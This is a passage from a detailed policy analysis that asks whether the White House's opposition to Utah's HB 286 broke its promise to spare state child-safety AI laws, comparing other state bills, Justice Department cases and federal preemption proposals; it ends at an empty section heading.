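Sacks's assurance is a closer case. In Hendrix's transcription, Sacks first said that the order gave the administration "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations", and then that it was not pushing back on kids' safety. A defender of the White House can argue that "pushing back" meant using those tools, and that a memo is not one of them. Sacks's radio promise not to "challenge the states" followed a question about the Justice Department's role, so it may have concerned only lawsuits.

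That reading is possible but strained. In ordinary English, an official who declares categorical opposition to a bill is pushing back on it. Sacks was also reassuring people who wanted to keep passing laws of this kind, and he gave no hint that the administration would oppose their bills in the legislature even if it didn't challenge their laws in court. A Utah legislator who heard him in December would have had good reason to be surprised by the February memo.

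Lobbying can count as a breach even though it seems milder than a lawsuit, because it can stop a law more completely. A promise not to use a strong measure normally allows a weaker one, as when a senator who promises not to filibuster a bill votes against it, but lobbying is not always weaker in its effect. A state can defend its law in court and win, and the carve-out then keeps the president's advisers from proposing to preempt it. If legislators abandon a bill, the state has no law to defend. If the White House persuaded Republican legislatures to drop every child-safety bill, the carve-out would still be intact, but it would protect only the laws of states that had ignored the White House.

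### Published defenses of the White House

Defenders of the opposition to HB 286 have mostly argued that the bill was unwise or that the federal government should act first. Only the White House has come close to answering the charge that the opposition contradicts the carve-out.

The administration's answer came from an official who told Axios in February that it "fully supports child safety" and had never barred a state from protecting children. This may well be literally true, since the memo did not forbid Utah to do anything and the White House had no power to do so. The official may also have meant that HB 286 was not a child safety protection, or that Utah could still pass a different child safety bill.

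But critics had accused the White House of opposing a child-safety bill after promising not to, rather than of forbidding anything. The statement addressed neither the promise nor the bill. An official who thought HB 286 was really about frontier models could have said so in an equally short statement.

House Speaker Mike Schultz partly defended the administration, saying he understood its concern about states and national security. If that was the objection, it concerned the rules on frontier models, and the White House could have held it without opposing the child protection plan. Schultz was also promising at the time to move ahead with HB 438, a separate bill on companion chatbots. Utah News Dispatch covered both bills in the same article and reported a White House objection only to HB 286. This supports the view that Utah could regulate children's chatbots without White House opposition,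 although the lack of a reported objection doesn't show that the White House accepted HB 438.

Cowley and Pignanelli (2026), political columnists for the Deseret News, were more sympathetic to the White House's general aim. Renae Cowley argued that Trump did not want a patchwork of state rules, that Utah had many other technology bills to deal with and that HB 286 was "not mission-critical this session". She preferred the state's existing AI office, which can relax rules for companies that test new uses of AI under supervision. Frank Pignanelli argued that the federal government usually moves quickly to regulate communications to prevent a patchwork, citing the telegraph in the 1840s and the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

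In Pignanelli's examples, Congress or a federal department acted, but Congress had failed twice in 2025 to pass a law on state AI rules. He seemed aware of this difference, since he thought Utah had reason to adopt its own framework in case the Supreme Court rejected the order. The columnists also believed Trump had asked Utah to drop the bill because it was inconsistent with the order. The memo does not mention the order, and neither columnist mentioned the order's exception for child safety. They disclosed that they represent companies and organizations with interests in the bills they discussed.

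A Deseret News opinion piece published February 12, the same day as the memo, made the most substantial case against the bill and was the only one of these defenses to criticize the child-safety provisions directly. It argued that a company building a model that could help children learn or get medical care would have to publish an assessment of how the model might harm them. Activists would then use the assessment to accuse the company of endangering children. The company would have to repair its reputation, and might slow down or abandon the model to avoid the trouble. Children would lose benefits such as help for dyslexic readers and faster emergency responses.

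This is a real drawback of disclosure laws, and it would be greatest for the companies that were most candid in their assessments. HB 286 limited it somewhat by letting companies publish summaries and redact trade secrets, and by applying the child-safety rules only to models in a company's own large chatbot. The piece gave no example of a company that had dropped a useful product for this reason. The argument is also awkward as a defense of the White House, because if officials opposed HB 286 out of dislike for the child protection plan, they were opposing the part that Sacks had said they would leave alone. They could avoid the inconsistency only by claiming that a plan that does children more harm than good is not a "protection", and nobody at the White House has claimed that.

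### The best reply on each side

The White House's best reply starts from Mintz's observation that the order does not exempt every law that invokes child safety. Such an exemption would be easy to abuse. California could add a page about minors to SB 53, Colorado could add one to its algorithmic discrimination law, and both states could then claim that the president had promised not to oppose those laws. Judging by its title, its longest plan and its origin in California, HB 286 was mainly a frontier AI law. Opposing it was therefore not an attack on child safety, just as voting against a tax bill that also raises veterans' benefits is not an attack on veterans.

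The comparison is fair, but a politician who has promised never to oppose veterans' benefits can vote against the combined bill and keep his promise only if he would accept the benefits on their own. Critics reply that the White House showed no sign of accepting the child-safety provisions on their own. In the memo, it called the whole bill "unfixable". If the public safety plan had been the problem, deleting it would have been an obvious fix, but officials offered no changes, according to the unnamed source quoted by Axios.

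The memo came 22 days before the session ended, which was enough time to cut a section from the bill. The parents' group ParentsRISE! complained in its letter to Utah's leaders that officials in Washington were "unwilling to engage with this bill on its merits". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Transformer that the White House had taken "something that was potentially negotiable and turned it into something existential".

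The critics have the stronger argument on this point. The White House could answer that "unfixable" meant only that HB 286 would no longer be the same bill without its rules on frontier models, and that Fiefia already had a child-focused bill in HB 438. That reading is reasonable, but it does not appear in the memo, and the official whom Axios asked about the bill two weeks later did not offer it. The White House has never published even a sentence in favor of the child protection plan, which would have been enough to protect it from the charge.

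### Which premises hold under each reading

The result depends mostly on what one takes the promise to be.

| Reading of the promise | Did the administration promise to leave state child-safety laws alone? | Was HB 286 such a law? | Did the promise rule out the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's text only | No, only that its advisers would not propose preempting them | In part | No |
| Sacks's spoken assurance | Yes | In part | Probably |
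| General spirit of the exception | Probably, though nobody has published the terms | In part, and more so by its stated purpose | Yes |

The White House did not violate the order. There is a good case that it went back on Sacks's assurance by opposing the child protection plan, but a poor one when it comes to the rules on catastrophic risk. How serious the breach was depends on why the White House opposed the bill.

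### Two explanations of the White House's conduct

The White House may have objected to state disclosure rules for frontier developers. If so, the child protection plan was lost along with rules that officials disliked for other reasons, and they were careless about a promise. Or the White House may object to nearly any state AI law until Congress acts, in which case the assurance about child safety meant almost nothing from the start.

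Some evidence supports the explanation that officials objected to the bill's frontier rules. Sacks had attacked SB 53 for making companies file reports, and the order singles out disclosure laws for scrutiny. Transformer reported that, in the week after the memo, Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in India that people should not focus on "safety and speculative risks". In the same address, he said the administration wanted a national framework that protects children. If officials did object to frontier rules, they were not simply repeating the industry's complaints. Model Republic notes that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that Meta had called it a "positive step", and Transformer found that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about Utah's bill.

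Other evidence suggests that the White House objects to state AI laws in general. Axios reported in March that it wanted states to back off "in almost all cases" until a federal framework passed. Later that month, according to NPR, Kratsios said companies need a certainty that "only congress can provide". An official who believes this has a reason to oppose both chatbot and frontier laws, since both add to the patchwork of state rules. Toscano thought the strategy was to make it "as painful as possible" for Republican states to pass anything worthwhile.

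Further opposition to bills like HB 286 would not settle the matter, because both explanations predict it. More useful evidence would come from cases where they predict different things:

- A state bill that regulates children's chatbots and leaves frontier developers alone. The White House should tolerate it if frontier rules are the problem, and resist it if state laws in general are.
- Offers to amend a mixed bill. Officials who object only to frontier rules have something to ask for, while officials who object to state laws as such do not.
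- The administration's proposals to Congress. If its concern is frontier disclosure, it has no reason to seek preemption of state rules on children's chatbots.

A Tennessee bill, like Utah's, combined transparency rules for AI companies with protections for younger users. The sponsor, Republican Senator Ken Yager, told a committee on April 7 that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said the new version did not regulate companies for being frontier developers and covered "only chatbots", Axios reported. A Nebraska bill on AI risk and transparency also became a narrower bill about chatbots after White House officials spoke to lawmakers there.

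Tennessee is the best evidence so far that the White House objected mainly to frontier rules. There it did what critics say it should have done in Utah, asking for the removal of what it disliked and letting a chatbot bill go forward. But the call came almost two months after the Utah memo, and after the billboards and the legislators' letter, so it may reflect a change of approach. Some of Axios' sources also described the outreach in both states as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. An administration that wanted no state AI laws might still settle for a chatbot bill if it could not stop the legislature from passing something.

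The most direct evidence would be a record of officials' conversations with Fiefia before the memo. If they told him he could keep the child protection plan by dropping the public safety plan, and he refused, most of the charge would fail. If he offered that trade and they turned it down, the White House was clearly opposing a child-safety law. The unnamed source's account is closer to the second possibility, but it is unclear from that account whether anyone proposed the trade.

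## How the White House treated other state AI bills and laws

The White House's treatment of other state bills can help show whether it objected to HB 286's frontier rules or to state AI laws in general. The closest comparison is a chatbot bill from the same sponsor, which Utah's legislature considered in the same weeks.

### Utah's HB 438

Fiefia's HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, has no rules for frontier developers and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Instead of asking companies for plans, it tells them what their chatbots may and may not do. The last version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), has three sets of duties:

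- For all users in Utah, a company would have had to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide, self-harm or harm to others, refer users who expressed such thoughts to crisis services, and label advertisements.
- For minors, the chatbot would have had to give a reminder every three hours that it was not human and that the user should take a break. The company could not have sold a minor's data. It would also have had to take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from encouraging drug use, sexual conduct, eating disorders or dangerous stunts.
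- Parents would have received tools to set time limits, control what the chatbot remembered and cut off access.

The state could have fined a company up to $2,500 per violation, far less than the $1 million in HB 286. A company that checked ages by a state-approved method would not have been liable for breaking the rules on minors.

HB 438, which legislative leaders presented as the better way to protect children, would have protected them from a different group of products than HB 286. It covers only chatbots presented as "primarily useful for" companionship or an ongoing emotional relationship. It would probably not have applied to ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. But HB 438 has no revenue or user threshold, so it would have covered a small start-up's companion app, which HB 286 left out.

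The bill also lost most of its disclosure rules. Fiefia's original text would have required companies to arrange independent evaluations of their safety protocols and report on them publicly. The last version requires only a yearly report to the state's AI office on crisis referrals and methods for preventing self-harm. Reminders for minors became less frequent than the hourly ones Utah News Dispatch had described in February. These changes made HB 438 less like HB 286, but nobody has reported that the White House asked for them.

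A House committee recommended HB 438 8–1 on February 12, the date of the White House memo against HB 286. The full House passed it 68–1 on February 20, after the memo had become public. The Senate voted it down 12–15 on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute. Its Senate sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, had criticized HB 286 for regulating how companies build models. He proposed the last version of HB 438 on the evening of March 5.

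No report mentions a White House objection to HB 438. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) attributes the failure of HB 286 and HB 438 to concerns about some of their provisions, but mentions White House opposition only to HB 286. Governor Cox told the station that the White House wants states to do everything they can to protect children. He called the loss of HB 438 one of his frustrations and hoped the legislature would pass it in the next session. He also said that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle innovation, which was less combative than his remarks in Washington in February.

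Cox's account of the White House's wishes is second-hand. But the White House's silence about HB 438 is more informative than silence about another state's bill would be. Federal officials were talking to its sponsor and writing to Utah's leaders while the legislature was considering it, so they almost certainly knew about it. They could have added HB 438 to the memo but did not. They may have raised it in private or expected it to fail, but the simplest explanation is that they found it acceptable.

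### Tennessee's SB 2171

Tennessee's Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act resembled HB 286 in both name and content. It would have required large AI companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks. Companies with chatbots used by minors would have had to publish child-safety plans covering physical harm and emotional distress.

Senator Ken Yager told a committee that he had amended the bill at the White House's suggestion. Because he said this on the record, it is the firmest evidence of federal involvement in any of these bills after Utah's. He also said the amendment would "delete some portions of the bill", Axios reported. A week later, Andrew Doris, an analyst at Secure AI Project, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the Senate's text included its feedback. His group supports such bills and had helped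 pay for the Utah poll on HB 286.

StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes the changes to the Tennessee bill, but StateScoop could not establish which of them came from the White House. The table compares them with HB 286.

| Change in Tennessee | HB 286 |
|---|---|
| Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same threshold |
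| Only chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users | Same |
| Only chatbots with $25 million in annual revenue | No such threshold |
| Public summaries in place of full internal disclosures | Also asked for summaries of assessments |
| Exemption for academic research | Similar exemption |
| Narrower definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
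| More specific protections for minors | Harm to a minor defined by comparison with a human |

Several of these amendments only brought the Tennessee bill in line with HB 286. The Tennessee bill also let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting standard, and HB 286 had a similar clause. If the White House wanted these changes, it is hard to understand why it called HB 286 "unfixable."

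The child-safety provisions survived, and StateScoop reported that the amendments strengthened them. It is less clear whether the rules on catastrophic risk survived. Yager said the bill now covered only chatbots, which suggests that he had cut them. But about a week later, StateScoop still described plans for catastrophic risks and a narrower definition of the term, which the bill would not need without those rules.

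Both accounts could be right if the amended bill still required a catastrophic-risk plan, but only from developers that also ran a large chatbot. In that case, the White House accepted more frontier regulation in Tennessee than Yager's summary implies, and it can't have objected to the Utah bill solely because it contained frontier rules.

Doris thought the bill fell within the order's exception because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models. The exception does cover child safety, but it does not mention transparency. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, disagreed with Doris in testimony by Bos (2026). By then the White House had sent Congress its recommendations, which would let states enforce general laws protecting children. NetChoice argued that this did not "rescue" the Tennessee child-safety plan, because the plan was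 a duty written specifically for AI companies. It said the bill was the kind of law the White House "has signaled it intends to challenge".

NetChoice wanted the bill to fail, so it had reason to exaggerate the federal threat. A few weeks later, the White House proposed an amendment that left the child-safety plan in place, which would be surprising if NetChoice's reading were right.

The bill stalled despite the amendments. On April 15 the Senate sent it back to committee. The next day the House passed its own version 94–0, and the Senate received that version on April 20. LegiScan's legislative tracking page *TN HB1898* (2026) shows no later Senate vote and no enactment. None of the reports explains why the Senate stopped, so it is unclear whether the White House played a part.

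On April 14 the Tennessee Senate replaced the text of SB 1700, a second bill on chatbots and minors, with an order for a study of possible AI regulation and passed that version, according to LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026). No report connects the White House to the change. State legislators reject or weaken many chatbot bills without federal pressure, as the defeat of HB 438 also shows.

### Nebraska and Florida

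Axios reported that Nebraska's LB 1083, Senator Tanya Storer's Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, began as a bill on risk management and disclosure by AI companies, much like measures in California and New York. It later became a narrower chatbot bill. Storer did not comment on the change, so, unlike in Tennessee, there is no sponsor's account of what White House officials asked for.

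Axios's sources disagreed about the outreach in the two states. Some called it an inappropriate pressure tactic, and one Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be." Another source described it as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities. Both descriptions could fit the same phone call, since it is hard for a Republican legislator to treat even a polite request from the White House as mere advice.

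Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which Governor Ron DeSantis backed, would have required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot. It also included consumer protections on other subjects, but it had no counterpart to HB 286's public safety plan. The state Senate passed it in early March. House Speaker Daniel Perez then told reporters that he would not take up the bill and that he shared the White House's view on state AI laws, according to Axios.

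Axios reported no direct contact between the White House and Perez about the bill. He may have expected the White House to object, or he may have opposed the bill anyway and found the White House's position convenient. His decision is therefore poor evidence of what federal officials wanted. It does show that their general message could stop a bill with real protections for children, whatever exceptions they intended. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett said he would ask for the White House's input on his bill to deny AI legal personhood, but only once the bill was ready.

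| Bill | Rules on children | Rules on frontier developers | Known White House action | Change in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Child protection plan, summaries, incident reports | Public safety plan and related duties | Memo of categorical opposition | None after the memo | Died in the House |
| Utah HB 438 | Limits on companion chatbots, tools for parents | None | None reported | Outside evaluation and public reports removed | Failed in the Senate, 12–15 |
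| Tennessee SB 2171 | Child-safety plan | Plan for catastrophic risks | Suggested an amendment | Narrowed; child provisions kept | House passed its version 94–0; no Senate vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | None reported in the original | Risk management and transparency | Spoke to lawmakers | Narrowed to chatbots | No enactment reported under this number |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Parental consent for companion chatbots | None | None reported | None reported | Passed the Senate; House speaker refused a vote |

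### The missing list of onerous laws

The order also gave federal agencies ways to act against laws that states had already passed. As a first step, the Commerce Department was supposed to publish its evaluation of onerous state laws by March 11, 2026. In the first week of March, Axios expected the evaluation within days.

Commerce had still not published its list of onerous state AI laws more than three months after it was due, according to a June 22 commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that argues for free enterprise in court. Commerce had therefore not named any law as onerous by then, including any child-safety law, but the delay is little evidence of which laws it would have chosen.

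The delay also left the Federal Communications Commission without a date for opening its proceeding on disclosure rules. The Federal Trade Commission, whose policy statement did not depend on Commerce, had also missed its deadline, though in April it said the statement would come "very soon". In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws it considers ideological. Its example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

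The broadband condition also depended on Commerce. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025) explained that officials were to send formal notices to states with onerous laws. Without a list, no states had been identified as having such laws, and Commerce had not issued its notice by June 22 either. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published on June 14, found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state.

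At least through mid-June, the condition did not cause any state to lose broadband money for protecting children. The threat could still have affected votes, since a legislator in a state with a lot of that money at stake might reasonably have waited for the list before voting.

### The Justice Department's two cases

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, within the order's deadline. It had filed no lawsuits by March, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026). Since then, the Justice Department is known to have entered two cases about state AI laws, both brought by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

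#### Colorado

xAI sued on April 9 to block Colorado's AI Act. On April 24 the department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. The law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in sensitive decisions, such as hiring. The Justice Department argued that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In its view the law made companies prevent even unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while it exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

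Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, which the court blocked three days later. The Washington Legal Foundation's commentary calls this the Task Force's first win. It is unclear whether the Task Force deserves the credit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's announcement didn't mention the Task Force, but the complaint does cite the order's policy, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Because the state agreed to pause enforcement so quickly, the case is a poor test of the constitutional argument.

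In the Colorado case, which did not involve child safety, the department challenged the law for much the same reason that Trump had given in the order.

#### Minnesota

The second case is much closer to the carve-out. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Lawmakers in the two chambers approved the ban by a combined 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Companies that let users make such images face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can edit photographs, sued in late July on free-speech grounds.

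On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, a document that lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It said that it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery. But it argued that the law went further than federal law in several ways:

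- Federal law applies only to people who act knowingly. In Minnesota a company can be liable whether or not it knew about an image.
- Federal law on images of adults depends on lack of consent. Minnesota's law can apply even when adults make images of themselves.
- Federal law exempts matters of public concern, and Minnesota's does not.
- Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" is so broad that the law could cover an AI-made picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

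The Justice Department also warned that states must not "hinder American national and economic security" with excessive measures. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing invoked Trump's December order.

Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the law, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He acknowledged that the constitutional issues "are complex", according to MPR News (2026). On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the department's arguments mattered.

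It is debatable whether this was a child-safety law. It protects anyone a viewer could identify, and most of the argument in court has been about adults. But children are among the victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which roughly 23,000, or under 1%, were of children. In its brief opposing xAI's request, the state stressed the amount of child sexual abuse material that such products generate.

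Separating the child-safety provisions from the others works fairly well for HB 286 but not here, because a single ban protects both adults and children. The department's objections can be partly separated. Those about consent and the man in the swimming pool concern adults. The objection about knowledge also affects children, because under the narrower rule the department described, a company that didn't know its tool was producing sexual images of a child would escape liability.

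The department did not sue Minnesota or ask the judge to block the law, so it technically kept Sacks's radio promise and a White House assurance, reported by the Associated Press, that it would not target state laws that seek to protect children. But it cited the president's order and supplied arguments to a company that was trying to stop a law protecting children and other people. A Minnesota legislator who had relied on the assurances would have some reason to complain, though less reason than Fiefia, because the department explained its objections.

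Pfefferkorn predicted that the administration would leave alone state bans on AI-made abuse images. That prediction did not really cover Minnesota's law, because it put the duty on the companies that provide the tools.

The department created another task force in November 2026, on the misuse of AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That job differs from challenging state laws, though the two could overlap.

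### State laws on children's chatbots

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed laws in the first half of 2026 on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children, according to the Associated Press. Many such laws require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, restrict how chatbots treat minors, and give parents some control. Connecticut bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage use.

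The Idaho and Nebraska measures are each called the Conversational AI Safety Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee SB 1700 CHAT Act 2026* (2026). Nebraska's is LB 1185, while the bill the White House helped to narrow is LB 1083.

The Justice Department is not known to have challenged any of these laws, and no report describes a White House campaign against them. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska matter most because Republicans run all three, so legislators there would have taken a memo like the one to Utah seriously. These laws are also written specifically for AI, so they would fall outside the exemption as NetChoice read it. If the White House had wanted to stop every state AI law until Congress acted, it would have had an obvious reason to intervene when three Republican legislatures regulated chatbots in one session.

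States kept passing laws on frontier AI. Illinois lawmakers approved one almost unanimously, requiring independent audits, which neither California nor New York had done. Its sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat and told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent." The Justice Department is not known to have sued over the Illinois, California or New York laws, though Axios had expected California's and New York's to be the first targets.

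### What the pattern supports

These cases suggest that the White House objected to HB 286 mainly for its frontier rules. The three bills it is known to have lobbied on, in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, all originally included transparency rules for AI developers similar to California's and New York's. After those talks, the Tennessee and Nebraska bills became chatbot bills. HB 438 and the chatbot laws in Idaho and Iowa had no such transparency rules, and no White House opposition to them was reported.

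Two cases fit this pattern less well. The Justice Department criticized Minnesota's ban even though the ban had no rules specifically for frontier developers. The administration may object more broadly to any state law that exposes AI companies to heavy liability, in which case it tolerated the chatbot laws partly because they are cheap to comply with. It also left frontier laws in Democratic states untouched, which has a practical explanation. The government must win a separate constitutional lawsuit to block each of those laws, but it can discourage a Republican legislature just by contacting lawmakers. Its choice of targets therefore reflects where it had influence as well as which laws it disliked.

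The lawsuits are particularly weak evidence of the administration's priorities, because the department only entered cases that xAI had already brought. It might have entered a case about children's chatbots or SB 53 if another plaintiff had brought one.

This evidence comes from very few cases. Yager is the only sponsor who has described on the record what the White House suggested, and he did so in a few sentences. The account of Nebraska depends on Axios and its sources. Reporters also tend to hear about conflicts, so they would probably miss a call that persuaded a legislator never to file a bill. They would also have little reason to write about an official who read a chatbot bill and had no complaints. Either could have happened where no opposition was reported.

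The comparison with Utah is also limited because the Tennessee amendment came after weeks of criticism over the memo. If officials would have accepted the same trade from Fiefia in February, they had a way to keep Sacks's promise in Utah and did not use it. Otherwise, they changed their position within two months, and the criticism is a likely reason.

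## What federal proposals since March 2026 would do to a law like HB 286

On March 20, 2026, two weeks after HB 286 died, the White House released its recommendations for a federal AI law. They are the most direct test of the carve-out, which limits only what the administration may propose to Congress. Members of the House, whom the carve-out does not bind, have since published a discussion draft and then a bill. These texts show what could happen to a state law like HB 286 if Congress preempted state AI rules.

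### The White House framework

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence has seven parts but no bill text, so Congress would have to turn its recommendations into law. EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* connects the framework to the December order, which called for such a proposal.

On child protection, the White House (2026) advised Congress not to stop states from enforcing "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI. On preemption, it asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still apply "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children" and laws against fraud, to AI developers and users.

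The framework's exception is narrower than the order's carve-out because it covers only laws that apply whether or not anyone used AI. The carve-out also protects state AI laws relating to child safety. Both protect a ban on possessing abuse images, but only the carve-out protects a rule just for chatbot companies. The narrower wording resembles what Sacks wrote on X three days before Trump signed the order.

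The phrase "particular laws to protect children" comes after "including", so it most naturally refers to examples of generally applicable laws. The part on children supports this narrower reading because it mentions only generally applicable laws. A state could still argue that the phrase means laws written for a particular problem, such as children's chatbots.

#### Whether the framework breaks the order

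The White House framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It did not list child-safety laws among them, and a modest rule on children's chatbots might not impose such a burden. The framework does not clearly propose preempting such a rule, but it lacks the carve-out's protection for child-safety laws.

The recommendation on AI development is harder to reconcile with the order. The White House wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", with no exception for children. A requirement that developers test each new model for sexual conversations with minors before releasing it, for example, would be a state AI law relating to child safety, but it would also regulate development. The order told the advisers not to propose preempting such a law if it was otherwise lawful, yet the framework appears to propose preempting it.

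On the more natural reading, the White House went beyond what the order allowed, at least for child-safety rules on AI development. Officials could reply that such rules are not "otherwise lawful". They called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and someone with that view might think the Constitution already forbids states to regulate it. But the carve-out hardly limits the advisers if they can remove a law from it just by doubting the law's constitutionality.

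#### The federal rules offered instead

The White House also wanted Congress to write federal rules for children's use of AI. Services that minors are likely to use would have to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. They would have to check ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, such as a parent's confirmation. Parents would get tools to manage privacy settings, screen time and content.

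In one respect these rules would be stronger than HB 286, which required companies to publish a plan but let them choose the safeguards. They might also apply to a start-up's companion app, since the White House suggested no minimum size. But the White House did not ask Congress to make companies publish child-safety plans, report harm to children or protect employees who report it, so parents would have little information about how well the safeguards worked.

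The framework has no counterpart to the public safety plan for catastrophic risk. Its closest recommendation is that national security agencies understand what frontier models can do and plan how to address any concerns, partly by consulting developers. The White House also opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

#### HB 286 under the framework

The public safety plan requirement would almost certainly be preempted, because it regulates AI development in any ordinary sense. Under HB 286, developers had to assess new models for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks of models they used only in-house.

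It is harder to tell whether the child protection plan requirement would survive. The exception for general laws does not cover it, because it was written for AI companies. But the bar on regulating development may not apply either, because most of the plan concerns chatbots that the public already uses. The requirement's survival would depend on whether Congress or a court considered it an undue burden. Companies could argue that writing a separate plan for one state is costly, and Utah could answer that most of them had already promised to make safety plans.

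The summaries of child-safety assessments are at greater risk because a company had to publish them before adding a new model to its chatbot. Reports of child-safety incidents look safer because they concern events after release. The framework does not mention whistleblowers, so Congress would have to decide whether Utah could protect them.

#### Carson's criticism

In Tech Policy Press, Carson argued that the White House had broken its promise on children by offering too little federal protection, failing to preserve state laws, and misunderstanding what protecting children from AI requires.

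His first complaint is mainly that the White House left out a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable measures against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. Children's groups had spent four years seeking one through the Kids Online Safety Act. The White House also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation", which Carson reads as opposition to the idea. His reading seems right, since courts would have to decide which measures are reasonable.

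Carson then argued that the limit to generally applicable laws would let states act only after a child had been hurt. A state could punish people who share abuse images but could not check, before a model's release, whether the developer had trained it on such images. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the planes.

The comparison is fair for rules on development, but less so for rules on chatbots already in use. Carson wrote that the White House would ban all state child-protection laws except general ones, but the text targets only AI laws that impose undue burdens. To support his argument about the promise, he quoted the order's statement of purpose, that a federal framework should "ensure that children are protected", but the White House can say that its proposed federal rules do this. The carve-out would have been stronger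 evidence because it is a promise about *state* laws, which is much harder to reconcile with the framework.

The framework also offers some evidence of why the White House opposed HB 286. Officials asked Congress to preempt more than rules on frontier developers, and they did not expressly spare state laws on children's chatbots. This suggests that their objection to HB 286 was not limited to its frontier rules. A few weeks later, though, they suggested an amendment to Tennessee's bill that kept its child-safety plan. They seem to have been more tolerant of such rules in practice than in their proposal to Congress.

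### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have left state laws on the use or deployment of AI in force.

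The House draft was not an administration bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of putting strict requirements on companies, and the draft had several. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, and to hire federally licensed organizations to check them. The plans would have resembled the public safety plan in HB 286, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

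#### What would have happened to the rules on catastrophic risk

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" state laws on frontier AI, and its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. HB 286's public safety plan came largely from SB 53, so it would have belonged on the same list. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Either way, Utah could not have enforced its own plan while the preemption lasted.

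Under this wording, Utah could have argued that part of its public safety plan requirement stayed in force. The plan covers a model's development, but it also covers decisions to release the model and the response to incidents after release, and the state could have argued that those two parts regulated deployment. Trahan's office evidently expected the state frontier laws to be preempted entirely, but a court would have had to start with the statute's text.

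Utah would have kept a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive incident reports and could have sued companies that broke the federal rules, according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million a day, so a company that filed a required report 30 days late could have owed up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of HB 286.

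#### What would have happened to the rules on children

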